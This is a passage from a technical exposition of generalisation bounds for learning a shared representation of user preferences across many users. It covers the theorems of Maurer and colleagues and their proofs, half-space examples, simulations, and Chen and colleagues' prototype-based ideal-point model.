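Theorem 1 concerns seen users. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{avg}}$ be the average risk on fresh comparisons from the $N$ training users, and $\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{avg}}$ its lowest possible value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

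$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{avg}}-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{avg}}\;\le\;\frac{c_1 L\,G}{Nm}+\frac{c_2\,Q\,\sup_\varphi\|\varphi(\bar{\mathbf X})\|}{m\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{Nm}},$$

where $\varphi(\bar{\mathbf X})$ lists the representation's values on all the training inputs. Theorem 2 concerns new users. With the same probability,

$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(\hat\varphi)-\mathcal{E}^*_\eta\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,G}{N\sqrt m}+\sqrt{2\pi}\,Q'\,\sup_\varphi\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\varphi(X)\|^2}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

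The numbers $Q$ and $Q'$ measure how flexible the personal part is. If that part is a weighted sum whose weight vector has length at most $B$, then $L$, $Q$ and $Q'$ are all at most $B$. The paper does not specify the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $\sqrt{2\pi}$ is about 2.5.

For many classes of representation, including deep networks of a suitable kind, $G$ grows like $\sqrt{Nm}$. Substituting this gives the rates at which the terms fall:

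| Cost | Seen users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the representation | $1/\sqrt{Nm}$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Fitting the personal weights | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Confidence | $1/\sqrt{Nm}$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |

The term for learning the representation vanishes as the number of training users grows, even if each answers only a few questions. This term includes the factor $L$ because large personal weights amplify any error in the representation.

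Adding training users does not reduce the term for fitting a new user's weights, because those weights must be learned from that user's own answers. The term does depend on the typical size of $\varphi(X)$. Suppose each of ten components takes the value 1 or −1 whenever it is active. If all ten are active on every input, $\mathbb{E}\|\varphi(X)\|^2$ is 10. If each is active on a tenth of inputs, as a component for humour might be, it is 1, and the term shrinks by a factor of about three. This reduction requires every representation in the class to be this selective, because the bound uses the largest value over the class.

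The confidence term accounts for the chance that the training users may be unrepresentative. Maurer and colleagues expect it to be very small, but this is doubtful for preference data. With $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 training users, it is 0.19 in Theorem 2, while the maximum loss is 1. In Theorem 1, with 45 comparisons from each of the same users, it is 0.03. With the 20 training users in the Reddit TLDR split, it is 1.3 in Theorem 2, so this term alone makes the bound on new users vacuous.

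### Why more comparisons per training user don't help

Maurer and colleagues use an extreme case, in which each task consists of a single point, to explain the difference between $1/\sqrt{Nm}$ for seen users and $1/\sqrt N$ for new ones. Suppose each user only ever gets one comparison, with the same prompt, responses and answer every time. Every later comparison from that user repeats the first, so 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 users contain only 1,000 different observations. Choosing a representation then amounts to learning one ordinary task from 1,000 examples, and the error falls as $1/\sqrt N$ whatever the value of $m$.

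The repetition does not hurt predictions for seen users. Their future comparisons repeat their past ones, so a model that fits the training data predicts their future comparisons correctly. But a new user may make a comparison that did not occur in training.

Real users are less repetitive, but a similar limit applies to them. A pollster who interviews 20 people for a week each will know them very well but still have a poor sample of the country. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) states this limit formally. Averages over randomly drawn tasks converge at the rate $1/\sqrt N$, even when $m$ is infinite. A proof that assumes only random draws from a population therefore cannot give a better rate for every population.

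Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) object in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* that this leaves the success of transfer learning partly unexplained, because practitioners often train on a few tasks with many examples each. Reddit TLDR, with thousands of pairs from each of a few annotators, fits that description. Both their paper and that of Du and colleagues add assumptions, for example that the training users' weights vary in every direction of the representation, and obtain a first term that falls as $Nm$ grows.

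### One sample size for old and new users

Baxter keeps all the training sets the same size mainly to simplify the analysis. In Theorem 2, the new user must also have the same $m$ as each training user, because the average training loss over the $N$ users estimates the loss that the new user's fitted weights will have on that user's own $m$ comparisons. If the new user had a different number of comparisons, the average would estimate the wrong quantity.

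The theorem as stated does not cover a company with 45 comparisons from each training user and 10 from each newcomer. The company can apply it by discarding 35 comparisons from each training user and setting $m=10$. The first term stays at order $1/\sqrt N$, and the second term correctly reflects the newcomer's 10 comparisons. In practice, discarding more than three quarters of the training data would probably produce a worse representation, but the bound does not account for this. Du and colleagues note that the method of Maurer and colleagues gives no better result when training users supply more comparisons than newcomers do.

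### Linear representations

Theorem 5 replaces the abstract quantities with ones that a data set can supply. Each component of the representation now measures the input along one of $K$ perpendicular directions, and the personal weights have length at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(\hat\varphi)-\mathcal{E}^*_\eta\;\le\;\sqrt{2\pi}\,B\left(K\sqrt{\frac{\|\hat C\|_1}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\,\|C\|_\infty}{m}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

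The same bound holds if each component then passes through a function such as the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero. The quantity $\|\hat C\|_1$ is the average squared length of the training inputs, and $\|C\|_\infty$ is the largest average squared component of an input along any one direction.

The ratio of the true $\|C\|_1$ to $\|C\|_\infty$ acts as an effective dimension. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in $D$ dimensions, $\|C\|_1=1$ and $\|C\|_\infty=1/D$, so the ratio is $D$. If nearly all the variation lies along three directions, the ratio is at most about 3, no matter how many numbers the embedding contains.

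On the sphere, the fitting term is proportional to $B\sqrt{K/(Dm)}$, while the standard bound for learning one user's preferences alone is proportional to $B\sqrt{1/m}$. Sharing therefore multiplies this term by $\sqrt{K/D}$, which is 0.2 when $K=2$ and $D=50$. If the inputs already have an effective dimension close to $K$, sharing gains nothing, and Maurer and colleagues advise against the extra computation.

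$B$ usually has to grow like $\sqrt D$ before the model can fit the data at all. This cancels the $D$ under the root, so high-dimensional inputs are not the advantage the formula might suggest. Sharing moves the penalty for high dimension into the first term, where additional users can offset it.

### What changed from Baxter's bounds

Baxter's proof uses covering numbers. It divides the class of representations into small balls, bounds the chance of failure for each ball, and adds up these chances. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ balls, where $d$ is roughly the number of parameters. The logarithm of the number of balls contributes a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to the bound. As a result, $\sqrt{1/N}$ becomes $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$, which is 2.6 times larger for 1,000 users. The Gaussian average avoids this logarithmic factor.

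It also makes the constants smaller. Suppose there is only one candidate representation, so the training users only show how well it works. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, Baxter's general theorem still requires about 130,000 users, while the confidence term of Maurer and colleagues falls to 0.1 with about 3,500.

A more basic improvement is that Theorem 5 contains no parameter count. Its bound holds even for infinite-dimensional inputs, provided their lengths and the weights stay bounded. A company can estimate most of the bound's terms from the training data. Baxter's framework is still more general in that it covers any family of hypothesis spaces, not only those that come from a shared representation. Covering numbers also give the faster rate $\ln N/N$ fairly easily when some model in the class predicts every label perfectly. Maurer and colleagues concede that this would be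 harder to show with their own technique.

### Half-spaces: when sharing provably wins

To show that sharing beats learning each task alone, Maurer and colleagues compare their upper bound for sharing with a lower bound on the error of separate learning, in an example where both are available. Comparing two upper bounds would not be enough, because the one for separate learning might be loose.

The inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in $D$ dimensions. Each task has a hidden direction $u$, and an input's label is positive when it lies in the half-space on the same side as $u$. All the hidden directions lie in one unknown $K$-dimensional subspace. For preferences, the input would be the difference between two responses' embeddings, scaled to length 1, and $u$ would be the user's taste. The user would always choose the response whose embedding lies further along $u$.

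A typical input has a component of only about $1/\sqrt D$ along $u$, whereas the truncated hinge loss reaches zero only when the prediction is at least 1. The weights must therefore be large. Setting $B=\sqrt D/(2\varepsilon)$ keeps the best achievable risk below $\varepsilon$, and Theorem 5 then gives

$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(\hat\varphi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{2\varepsilon}\left(K\sqrt{\frac DN}+\sqrt{\frac Km}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

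A small $\varepsilon$ lowers the first term and raises the second. The best compromise turns these two terms into

$$\sqrt{2\sqrt{2\pi}\left(K\sqrt{\frac DN}+\sqrt{\frac Km}\right)}.$$

(The paper prints this without the leading 2, which makes it too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) The expression is small when $m\gg K$ and $N\gg K^2D$.

The lower bound covers every algorithm that treats all directions alike, in the sense that rotating the data merely rotates the answer. This includes all kernel methods, but not methods such as the lasso, which favour solutions that use few coordinates. With $m<D$ examples of a single task, any such algorithm has an error of at least

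$$\frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{\frac{D-m}{D}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{D}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $D=4{,}096$, $m=50$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 0.31, against 0.5 for guessing. Fifty examples reveal nothing about the thousands of directions in which none of them lies.

Together, these conditions give $K\ll m\ll D$ and $N\gg K^2D$, the regime that Maurer and colleagues call safe. Each user supplies enough comparisons to determine $K$ weights but far too few to determine $D$. If $m$ is comparable to $D$, a user's preferences can be learned from their own comparisons alone. If $N$ is too small, the representation is unreliable.

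Aliakbarpour and colleagues later found how much data it takes to learn half-spaces without assuming anything about the distribution of inputs. For a fixed set of seen users, sharing a linear representation does not reduce the data needed until there are more users than components. After that, each user needs a number of examples proportional to $K+KD/N$. For $K=2$, $D=50$ and $N=150$, this expression is about 2.7, compared with 51 for learning each user separately.

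They also show that a newcomer and a training user can need very different numbers of examples. If some representation allows perfect predictions for everyone, $K+2$ examples per training user are enough to learn a good one, but $K+1$ are not. A half-space can fit almost any $K+1$ labelled points, so a data set that small cannot show that a representation is bad. With one more example, a bad representation will sometimes make a user's answers impossible to fit, and the algorithm chooses the representation for which this happens least often. However, the number of training users required grows exponentially in $K$, and fitting a newcomer accurately still takes about $K/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Human comparisons are also too noisy to satisfy the assumption of perfect predictions.

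### Simulations and the size of the bounds

Maurer and colleagues simulated the half-space example with $D=50$, varying both $N$ and $m$ from 5 to 150 and using $K=2$ and $K=5$. They tested each learned representation on 50 new tasks and compared its error with that of learning each task alone, averaging over ten repetitions. The shared representation had lower error when there were many training tasks with few examples each. In that region the learned directions were also close to the true ones, which indicates that the advantage came from the representation.

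In further runs they set the wrong number of components. Using five when there were really two reduced the benefit slightly. Using two when there were really five hurt performance badly, though sharing still beat separate learning in the same region. They also added enough noise to flip about a quarter of the labels, and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller differences. This is encouraging for human data, where contradictory answers are common.

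The theoretical diagram marks the values of $N$ and $m$ at which the upper bound for sharing is below the lower bound for separate learning. It resembles the simulated results in shape but not in scale. It uses $D=100{,}000$, with $m$ up to $10^5$ and $N$ up to $10^{11}$. For $K=2$, sharing is first provably better at about 800 million users under the printed formula, and at more than ten billion, which exceeds the world's population, under the corrected one. With a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the bounds do not prove an advantage for any number of users. In the largest simulated setting, with 150 tasks and 150 examples of each, the upper bound on the risk is about 3, although a risk cannot exceed 1.

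Maurer and colleagues attribute the gap partly to loose estimates in both bounds and partly to the example, which loses their theorem's independence of the input dimension and its tolerance of imperfect models. The second explanation seems right. A linear representation has about $KD$ parameters, so a bound based on parameter count would probably require $N$ to grow only like $KD$ here, not $K^2D$.

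Baxter found a similar gap between his bound and an experiment. In earlier work with Bartlett, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others. The bound requires the number of tasks to be at least proportional to the number of network parameters, which was several hundred thousand. Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are ever necessary, and suspected that the bound is loose because it does not account for how simple the task-specific part of the model is.

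## Why the learning-to-learn bound holds

For new users, Theorem 2 limits how far the risk of the learned representation can exceed the lowest risk that any representation and weights could reach. A company cannot observe either risk, but it can measure its model's error on the $N$ training users, and the proof by Maurer and colleagues links both risks to that error.

### Four differences

Take a representation $\varphi$ and one user's $m$ comparisons $\mathbf Z$. The user's *best-fit error* is the lowest average loss that any personal weights reach on those comparisons:

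$$e_\varphi(\mathbf Z)=\min_{w}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_w(\varphi(X_j)),Y_j\big).$$

Once $\varphi$ is fixed, each training user's weights affect only that user's loss. Joint training therefore amounts to choosing the representation with the lowest average best-fit error, $\hat\varphi$. Let $\varphi^*$ be the ideal representation, which attains the benchmark $\mathcal{E}^*_\eta$. The excess risk then splits into four differences:

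$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{E}_\eta(\hat\varphi)-\mathcal{E}^*_\eta
={}&\Big(\mathcal{E}_\eta(\hat\varphi)-\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i e_{\hat\varphi}(\mathbf Z_i)\Big)\\
&+\Big(\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i e_{\hat\varphi}(\mathbf Z_i)-\tfrac1N\sum_i e_{\varphi^*}(\mathbf Z_i)\Big)\\
&+\Big(\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i e_{\varphi^*}(\mathbf Z_i)-\mathbb E\,e_{\varphi^*}(\mathbf Z)\Big)\\
&+\Big(\mathbb E\,e_{\varphi^*}(\mathbf Z)-\mathcal{E}^*_\eta\Big).
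\end{aligned}$$

Each line starts from the quantity that the line above subtracted, so everything in between cancels. In the earlier example with a benchmark of 0.20 and a learned representation at 0.27, the numbers might be:

| Difference | Example | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the learned representation minus its training error | 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12 | Theorem 14, below |
| Training error of the learned representation minus that of the ideal one | 0.15 − 0.17 = −0.02 | 0 |
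| Training error of the ideal representation minus its expected value | 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01 | Hoeffding's inequality |
| Expected training error of the ideal representation minus the benchmark | 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04 | 0 |

The learned representation can't have a higher training error than the ideal one, because the ideal one was among the candidates and training picked the candidate with the lowest error. This is the only step that requires that training find the exact minimum.

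The ideal representation's expected training error can't exceed the benchmark, because weights fitted to a sample have, on average, no more error on that sample than the truly best weights. Suppose a user answers by flipping a coin, and the model has a single feature whose weight can only be 1 or −1. Either weight will get half of the user's future answers wrong on average. But on ten past answers, the better of the two gets only 3.8 wrong on average, because the weight is fitted to those answers.

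Let $w^*_\mu$ be the weights with the lowest true risk for user $\mu$. The best-fit error is at most the average loss of $w^*_\mu$ on the same comparisons. In expectation, that average equals the true risk of $w^*_\mu$, because the comparisons come from the same source as future ones. Averaging this risk over users gives the benchmark, so the expected best-fit error is at most the benchmark.

### One fixed representation

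The ideal representation doesn't depend on the training data. Its best-fit errors on the $N$ training users are therefore $N$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, all from the same distribution. For such numbers, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average exceeds its expected value by $s$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2Ns^2}$. Setting this probability to $\delta/2$ gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_{\varphi^*}(\mathbf Z_i)-\mathbb E\,e_{\varphi^*}(\mathbf Z)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

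With 1,000 users and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.04.

This argument fails for the learned representation, because training selected it for its low error on these particular users. For any one representation, the chance that the average over 1,000 users is too low by 0.05 or more is at most 0.7%. Among a million candidates, however, up to an expected 6,700 could be that far off, and training favours these. For a finite list, we could add up the failure probabilities, which total only 0.2% for a million candidates at a gap of 0.1. But a neural network has infinitely many settings, so the proof needs another way to measure the range of representations that training could produce.

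### One data point per user

The risk of a representation differs from its training error for two reasons, and the proof treats them separately:

$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(\varphi)-\frac1N\sum_i e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i)=\Big(\mathcal{E}_\eta(\varphi)-\mathbb E\,e_\varphi(\mathbf Z)\Big)+\Big(\mathbb E\,e_\varphi(\mathbf Z)-\frac1N\sum_i e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i)\Big).$$

The first bracket is needed because a newcomer's weights fit the newcomer's own $m$ answers better than they predict new ones. The second is needed because the training users may be easier to fit than newcomers.

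The proof bounds the gap in error between training users and unseen users by treating each user's best-fit error as a single data point. If 1,000 users supply 45 comparisons each, the 45,000 comparisons reduce to 1,000 errors. Comparisons from the same user are dependent because they reflect that user's taste, but the 1,000 errors are independent, so ordinary learning theory applies to them, with users as the examples.

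The tool is a uniform bound that Maurer and colleagues take from Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. The usual proof imagines a second group of $N$ users from the same population. If the training error is far too low for some representation, the two groups will tend to have very different average errors under it. Both groups come from the same source, so swapping the $i$th user of one with the $i$th user of the other doesn't change the probabilities. We can make each swap by coin flip, which puts a random sign on each user's contribution. The two groups can then differ greatly only if some representation produces errors that line up with random signs. Replacing the signs with normally distributed numbers $\gamma_i$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

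$$\sup_{\varphi}\Big(\mathbb E\,e_\varphi(\mathbf Z)-\frac1N\sum_i e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i)\Big)\le\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{N}\,G_e+\sqrt{\frac{9\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad G_e=\mathbb E_\gamma\sup_\varphi\sum_{i=1}^N\gamma_i\,e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i).$$

The factor $\sqrt{2\pi}$ is a 2 for the two groups times $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ for the change from signs to normal numbers.

### Comparing Gaussian processes

$G_e$ is hard to calculate because each best-fit error requires a minimisation over weights. The next step replaces $G_e$ with the Gaussian average $G$ of the representation class, which depends only on the values $\varphi_k(X_{ij})$.

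Picture each representation as a point on a map, and let random noise give every point a height. If the heights are jointly normal, they form a *Gaussian process*. The proof compares two of them:

$$\Omega_\varphi=\sum_{i}\gamma_i\,e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i),\qquad \Xi_\varphi=\frac{L}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i,j,k}\gamma_{ijk}\,\varphi_k(X_{ij}).$$

$\Omega$ uses one random number per user, and its expected supremum is $G_e$. $\Xi$ uses a separate random number for every component on every comparison, and its expected supremum is $LG/\sqrt m$.

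By the comparison theorem, the expected maximum of $\Xi$ is at least that of $\Omega$ if the mean squared difference in height between every pair of points is at least as large in $\Xi$ as in $\Omega$. For example, suppose there are two points, each with a standard normal height. As the mean squared difference rises from 0 (the heights always agree) to 2 (they are independent) to 4 (one is always minus the other), the expected maximum rises from 0 to 0.56 to 0.80.

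Maurer and colleagues call this theorem Slepian's lemma. Strictly, Slepian's lemma requires the two processes to have equal variances, as *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) explains, and the variances of $\Omega$ and $\Xi$ generally differ. The version for expected maxima, usually called the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, doesn't require equal variances. Chatterjee (2008), in *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality*, gives a short proof for finite collections. He gradually blends the first process into the second and tracks the expected value of a smoothed maximum. This value changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum, over all pairs, of how much farther apart the pair is in the second process than in the first. The weights are never negative, so if no pair is closer together in the second process, the expected maximum can't fall.

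It remains to check the distances. Suppose we replace $\varphi$ with $\varphi'$. The lowest points of two functions differ by no more than the functions themselves do anywhere, so a user's best-fit error changes by at most the largest change in average loss under any fixed weights. The loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and $f_w$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, so the loss on a comparison changes by at most $L$ times the change in the representation. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which gives

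$$\big(e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i)-e_{\varphi'}(\mathbf Z_i)\big)^2\le\frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\big\|\varphi(X_{ij})-\varphi'(X_{ij})\big\|^2.$$

Summing both sides over users gives the mean squared difference in $\Omega$ on the left and in $\Xi$ on the right. The theorem therefore implies $G_e\le LG/\sqrt m$, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2\pi}/N$ gives the representation term of Theorem 2.

The averaging step can make the bound much looser. For example, with $L=2$ and $m=25$, if the new representation differs by 0.1 on every comparison, the user's error can change by at most 0.2, which is also the limit the inequality gives. If it differs by 0.1 on only one comparison, the error can change by at most 0.008, but the inequality still allows 0.04.

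Maurer and colleagues used Gaussian noise because they knew of no equivalent comparison for random signs. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, then proved a substitute that works with random signs and doesn't need Slepian's lemma. It introduces a multiplicative factor of $\sqrt2$, which the paper's final formula for learning-to-learn omits. Gaussian averages can exceed their random-sign counterparts by a logarithmic factor, so the newer inequality can give a tighter bound for some classes.

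Aliakbarpour and colleagues also reduce each user to a single best-fit error, but they use the 0–1 loss, which isn't Lipschitz, so the distance check above fails. They instead measure complexity by the pseudodimension, the largest number of data sets on which the class can put the errors above or below chosen thresholds in every possible pattern. For linear representations and half-spaces, it is at most of order $KDm$, up to logarithms, and the resulting number of training users is of order $K^2D/\varepsilon^4$ for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. This bound needs no assumptions about margins or input lengths, but it always grows with $D$. A newcomer can also supply a different number of examples from the training users, because each training user has about $K/\varepsilon^2$ examples, enough for the best-fit error to approximate the best achievable error for that user.

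### Where the $1/\sqrt m$ term comes from

The other bracket compares a newcomer's risk with their training error. The representation can be treated as fixed because the newcomer's answers were not used to choose it. The weights do depend on those answers, so the proof bounds the largest gap between risk and training error over all weights. It does this by repeating the random-sign argument with the newcomer's $m$ comparisons in place of the $N$ users.

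When $f_w$ is a weighted sum and $w$ has length at most $B$, the weights that fit the noise best point along the noisy sum of the features:

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\sum_{j=1}^m\gamma_j\langle w,\varphi(X_j)\rangle=B\,\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^m\gamma_j\,\varphi(X_j)\Big\|.$$

The random contributions partly cancel. If every $\varphi(X_j)$ has length 1, the expected length of the sum is at most $\sqrt m$, although the lengths of the $m$ vectors add up to $m$. Dividing by $m$ and including the factor $\sqrt{2\pi}$ gives $\sqrt{2\pi}\,B/\sqrt m$. With $B=1$, this is 0.50 for 25 comparisons and 0.25 for 100. For other kinds of $f_w$, the constant $Q'$ replaces $B$. In general, the result is also multiplied by the typical length of $\varphi(X)$.

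This step adds nothing to the confidence term, because the risk is already an average over newcomers and their answers, and so the proof needs only the expected size of the gap.

### The uniform bound

Adding the two brackets gives Theorem 14. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every representation in the class satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(\varphi)\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_\varphi(\mathbf Z_i)+\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,G}{N\sqrt m}+\sqrt{2\pi}\,Q'\sup_{\varphi'}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\|\varphi'(X)\|^2}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{9\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

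Theorem 2 follows when we apply this to $\hat\varphi$ and add the Hoeffding bound for the ideal representation $\varphi^*$. If we allot $\delta/2$ to each bound, the two confidence terms add up to at most $\sqrt{8\ln(4/\delta)/N}$, because $3/\sqrt2+1/\sqrt2=\sqrt8$. With 1,000 users and $\delta=0.05$, the term from Theorem 14 is about 0.14 and the Hoeffding term is about 0.04.

A second version of Theorem 14 replaces the expectation over the population with the observed training inputs, so a company can evaluate it without knowing how inputs are distributed. Its confidence term is larger, at $\sqrt{16\ln(4/\delta)/N}$. For 1,000 users this is 0.26, compared with 0.13 in the first version.

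Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use variance, so its bounds can be looser than necessary. The average error over $N$ users fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt N$, but these fluctuations nearly cancel when we compare two representations that do almost equally well for each user. A *Bernstein condition* expresses this by requiring the variance of the excess loss to shrink along with its expected value. *Learning to Infer* (2026) uses such a condition for networks that train on many statistical tasks with squared error, and obtains a bound of order $1/N$ up to complexity and confidence factors. *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (Riou and Alquier, 2023) proves that the condition always holds across tasks for the Gibbs algorithm, which draws a model at random from a prior reweighted to favour low training loss. Learning the prior from $N$ tasks then adds a term of order $1/N$ to the bound. This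 result doesn't carry over directly to weights that simply minimise the loss.

### Training that misses the minimum

Theorem 2 assumes that training finds the exact minimum, but joint training can stop before reaching it. If the average error is then $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, the excess-risk bound rises by $\varepsilon$. In a non-convex problem the minimum is unknown, so $\varepsilon$ is too. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their excess-risk bounds may mean little in practice in that case.

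Theorem 14 avoids this difficulty because it holds for all representations at once, however training found them. Suppose training stops at an average error of 0.18 when 0.15 was possible. The risk is then at most 0.18 plus the other three terms, and the company doesn't need to know that 0.15 was possible. The company can also run training from ten starting points and keep the best result without weakening the guarantee. The bound also covers training that gives extra weight to poorly served users, as long as the average on the right-hand side weights all users equally.

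The training users' weights needn't be optimal either. Any weights have an average loss at least as high as the best-fit error, so the observed training error is still an upper limit on that error. The newcomer's weights matter more, since the risk is defined using weights that minimise the newcomer's loss. But the proof bounds the gap between risk and training error for all weights, so stopping within $\varepsilon$ of the newcomer's minimum raises the risk bound by at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee therefore also covers methods that adapt in a few gradient steps, provided their training loss is close to the minimum.

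In a reward-feature model, adaptation can stay convex because the log loss can be scaled into the required range. If bounded weights and features keep every reward gap between −3 and 3, the loss never exceeds 3.05, so dividing it by 3.05 is enough. Capping the loss instead would generally destroy its convexity.

Theorem 14 lacks the comparison with the ideal representation. A company with a training error of 0.40 gets a valid but poor guarantee, and can't tell from it whether the optimiser or the model class caused the error. In the simulations by Maurer and colleagues, gradient methods did well despite the non-convexity. On the half-space tasks, the training error for seen users was always below 0.1 and averaged less than 0.04. The bound is therefore large in that setting mainly because of its complexity terms, which better optimisation can't reduce.

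### The assumptions and where the proof uses them

| Assumption | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| Training users and newcomers come independently from one population | The average best-fit error of $N$ users estimates that of newcomers, both in Hoeffding's inequality and in the uniform bound |
| Each user's comparisons are independent and come from the same source as the test comparisons | The ideal representation's expected training error can't exceed the benchmark, and the newcomer's noise partly cancels to give $1/\sqrt m$ |
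| A newcomer answers as many comparisons as each training user | Best-fit errors have the same distribution for newcomers and training users |
| The loss lies between 0 and 1 | One user can change the average by at most $1/N$, which gives the confidence terms |
| The loss and $f_w$ are Lipschitz | A small change in the representation causes a small change in the best-fit error, so the Gaussian comparison applies |
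| The personal part has limited flexibility, for example $\lVert w\rVert\le B$ | The newcomer's weights can fit only a limited amount of noise |
| The class of representations is fixed before training and has a Gaussian average of order $\sqrt{Nm}$ | The uniform bound covers whichever representation training picks, and its complexity term falls as $1/\sqrt N$ |
| The newcomer's weights minimise the loss on the newcomer's answers | The newcomer's training error equals the best-fit error |
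| Training finds the exact minimum | The learned representation's training error can't exceed the ideal one's (Theorem 2 only) |

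## The bound for new users in the ideal point model

Getting a numerical bound from the general theorem requires choosing a preference model and working out how complex its shared and personal parts are. Chen and colleagues did this for PAL-A, in which each user's ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes. Their theorems require the learned function $f$ to be linear, so they cover neither PAL-B nor the two-layer networks trained on real data in the same paper.

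### Distances as a linear formula

Let $x$ be the embedding of a response together with its prompt, and let $f(x)=Ax$ for some $D\times D$ matrix $A$. With $M=A^\top A$, the squared distance between a response and the ideal point $a$ is

$$(x-a)^\top M(x-a)=x^\top Mx-2x^\top Ma+a^\top Ma.$$

The last part is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when we subtract. Now write $a=Pw$, where the columns of $P$ are the prototypes and $w$ holds the user's weights. For a left response $x_l$ and a right response $x_r$, the difference in squared distance is

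$$x_l^\top Mx_l-x_r^\top Mx_r+(x_l-x_r)^\top Qw,\qquad Q=-2MP.$$

If this is negative, the left response is closer to the ideal point and the user prefers it. All users share $M$ and $Q$, but each user has their own $w$.

Take $D=2$ and let $M$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that squared differences in the first coordinate count four times as much. The prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the responses are $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$. The quadratic part is $2.08-2.92=-0.84$, and the two prototypes contribute 1.6 and −2.8. A user with weights $w$ and $1-w$ therefore has a score of

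$$-0.84+1.6w-2.8(1-w)=4.4w-3.64,$$

and prefers the left response if $w$ is below about 0.83.

Canal and colleagues had already used this substitution for users without prototypes. Each of their users has a vector $v=-2Ma$ of $D$ free numbers, which they call the pseudo-ideal point. The difference in distance is jointly linear in $M$ and $v$, so training them together is a convex problem. Joint training in PAL is not convex because the model multiplies two unknowns, $Q$ and $w$.

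Both analyses limit the size of the unknowns. In Chen and colleagues' version, the squared entries of $M$ sum to at most $\zeta_M^2$, each column of $Q$ has length at most $\zeta_v$, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant $L$. To turn their bounds into rates, they follow Canal and colleagues in setting $\zeta_M=D$ and $\zeta_v=\sqrt D$, which allows every entry of $M$ and $Q$ to have magnitude about 1. They also assume that the two items in every comparison are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in $D$ dimensions.

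### Seen users: about K comparisons instead of about D

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues concerns the $N$ training users. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their average excess risk on new pairs is at most

$$12L\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_M^2+\big(\tfrac{KN}{D}+K\big)\zeta_v^2}{Nm}}\;\log(N+D)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{Nm}}.$$

With the sizes above, and without constants and logarithms, this becomes

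$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}}\right).$$

The numerator is roughly the number of unknown parameters: on the order of $D^2$ for the shared distance, $KD$ for the prototypes, and $K$ for each of the $N$ users. The denominator is the number of comparisons. The corresponding bound of Canal and colleagues has $D^2+DN$ in the numerator because each user in their model has $D$ parameters.

As $N$ grows, each user's share of the common unknowns shrinks towards zero. The bound then approaches $\sqrt{K/m}$ with prototypes and $\sqrt{D/m}$ without, so a seen user has to answer on the order of $K$ comparisons instead of $D$. Chen and colleagues state this for $N$ of order $D^2$, although $D^2/K$ users are enough to bring the $D^2$ part down to the size of the $KN$ part. The bound of Canal and colleagues needs only about $D$ users to reach its limit, but that limit is much higher.

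The notation $\tilde O$ hides a logarithm that matters here. When $D=768$ (a common embedding size), $L=1$, and there are two prototypes and a million users, the main term of Theorem 1 is about $267/\sqrt m$. Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the older bound, without prototypes, and its main term is only $166/\sqrt m$. As printed, the bound with prototypes is therefore worse. This is because the last simplification in the proof multiplies the whole expression by $\log(N+D)$, about 14 in this case, when most of it needs only the square root of that logarithm. If we stop a few lines earlier, the main term is about $24/\sqrt m$. The bound with prototypes then falls below 1 at about 600 comparisons per user, compared with 28,000 without prototypes.

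### What the prototypes add

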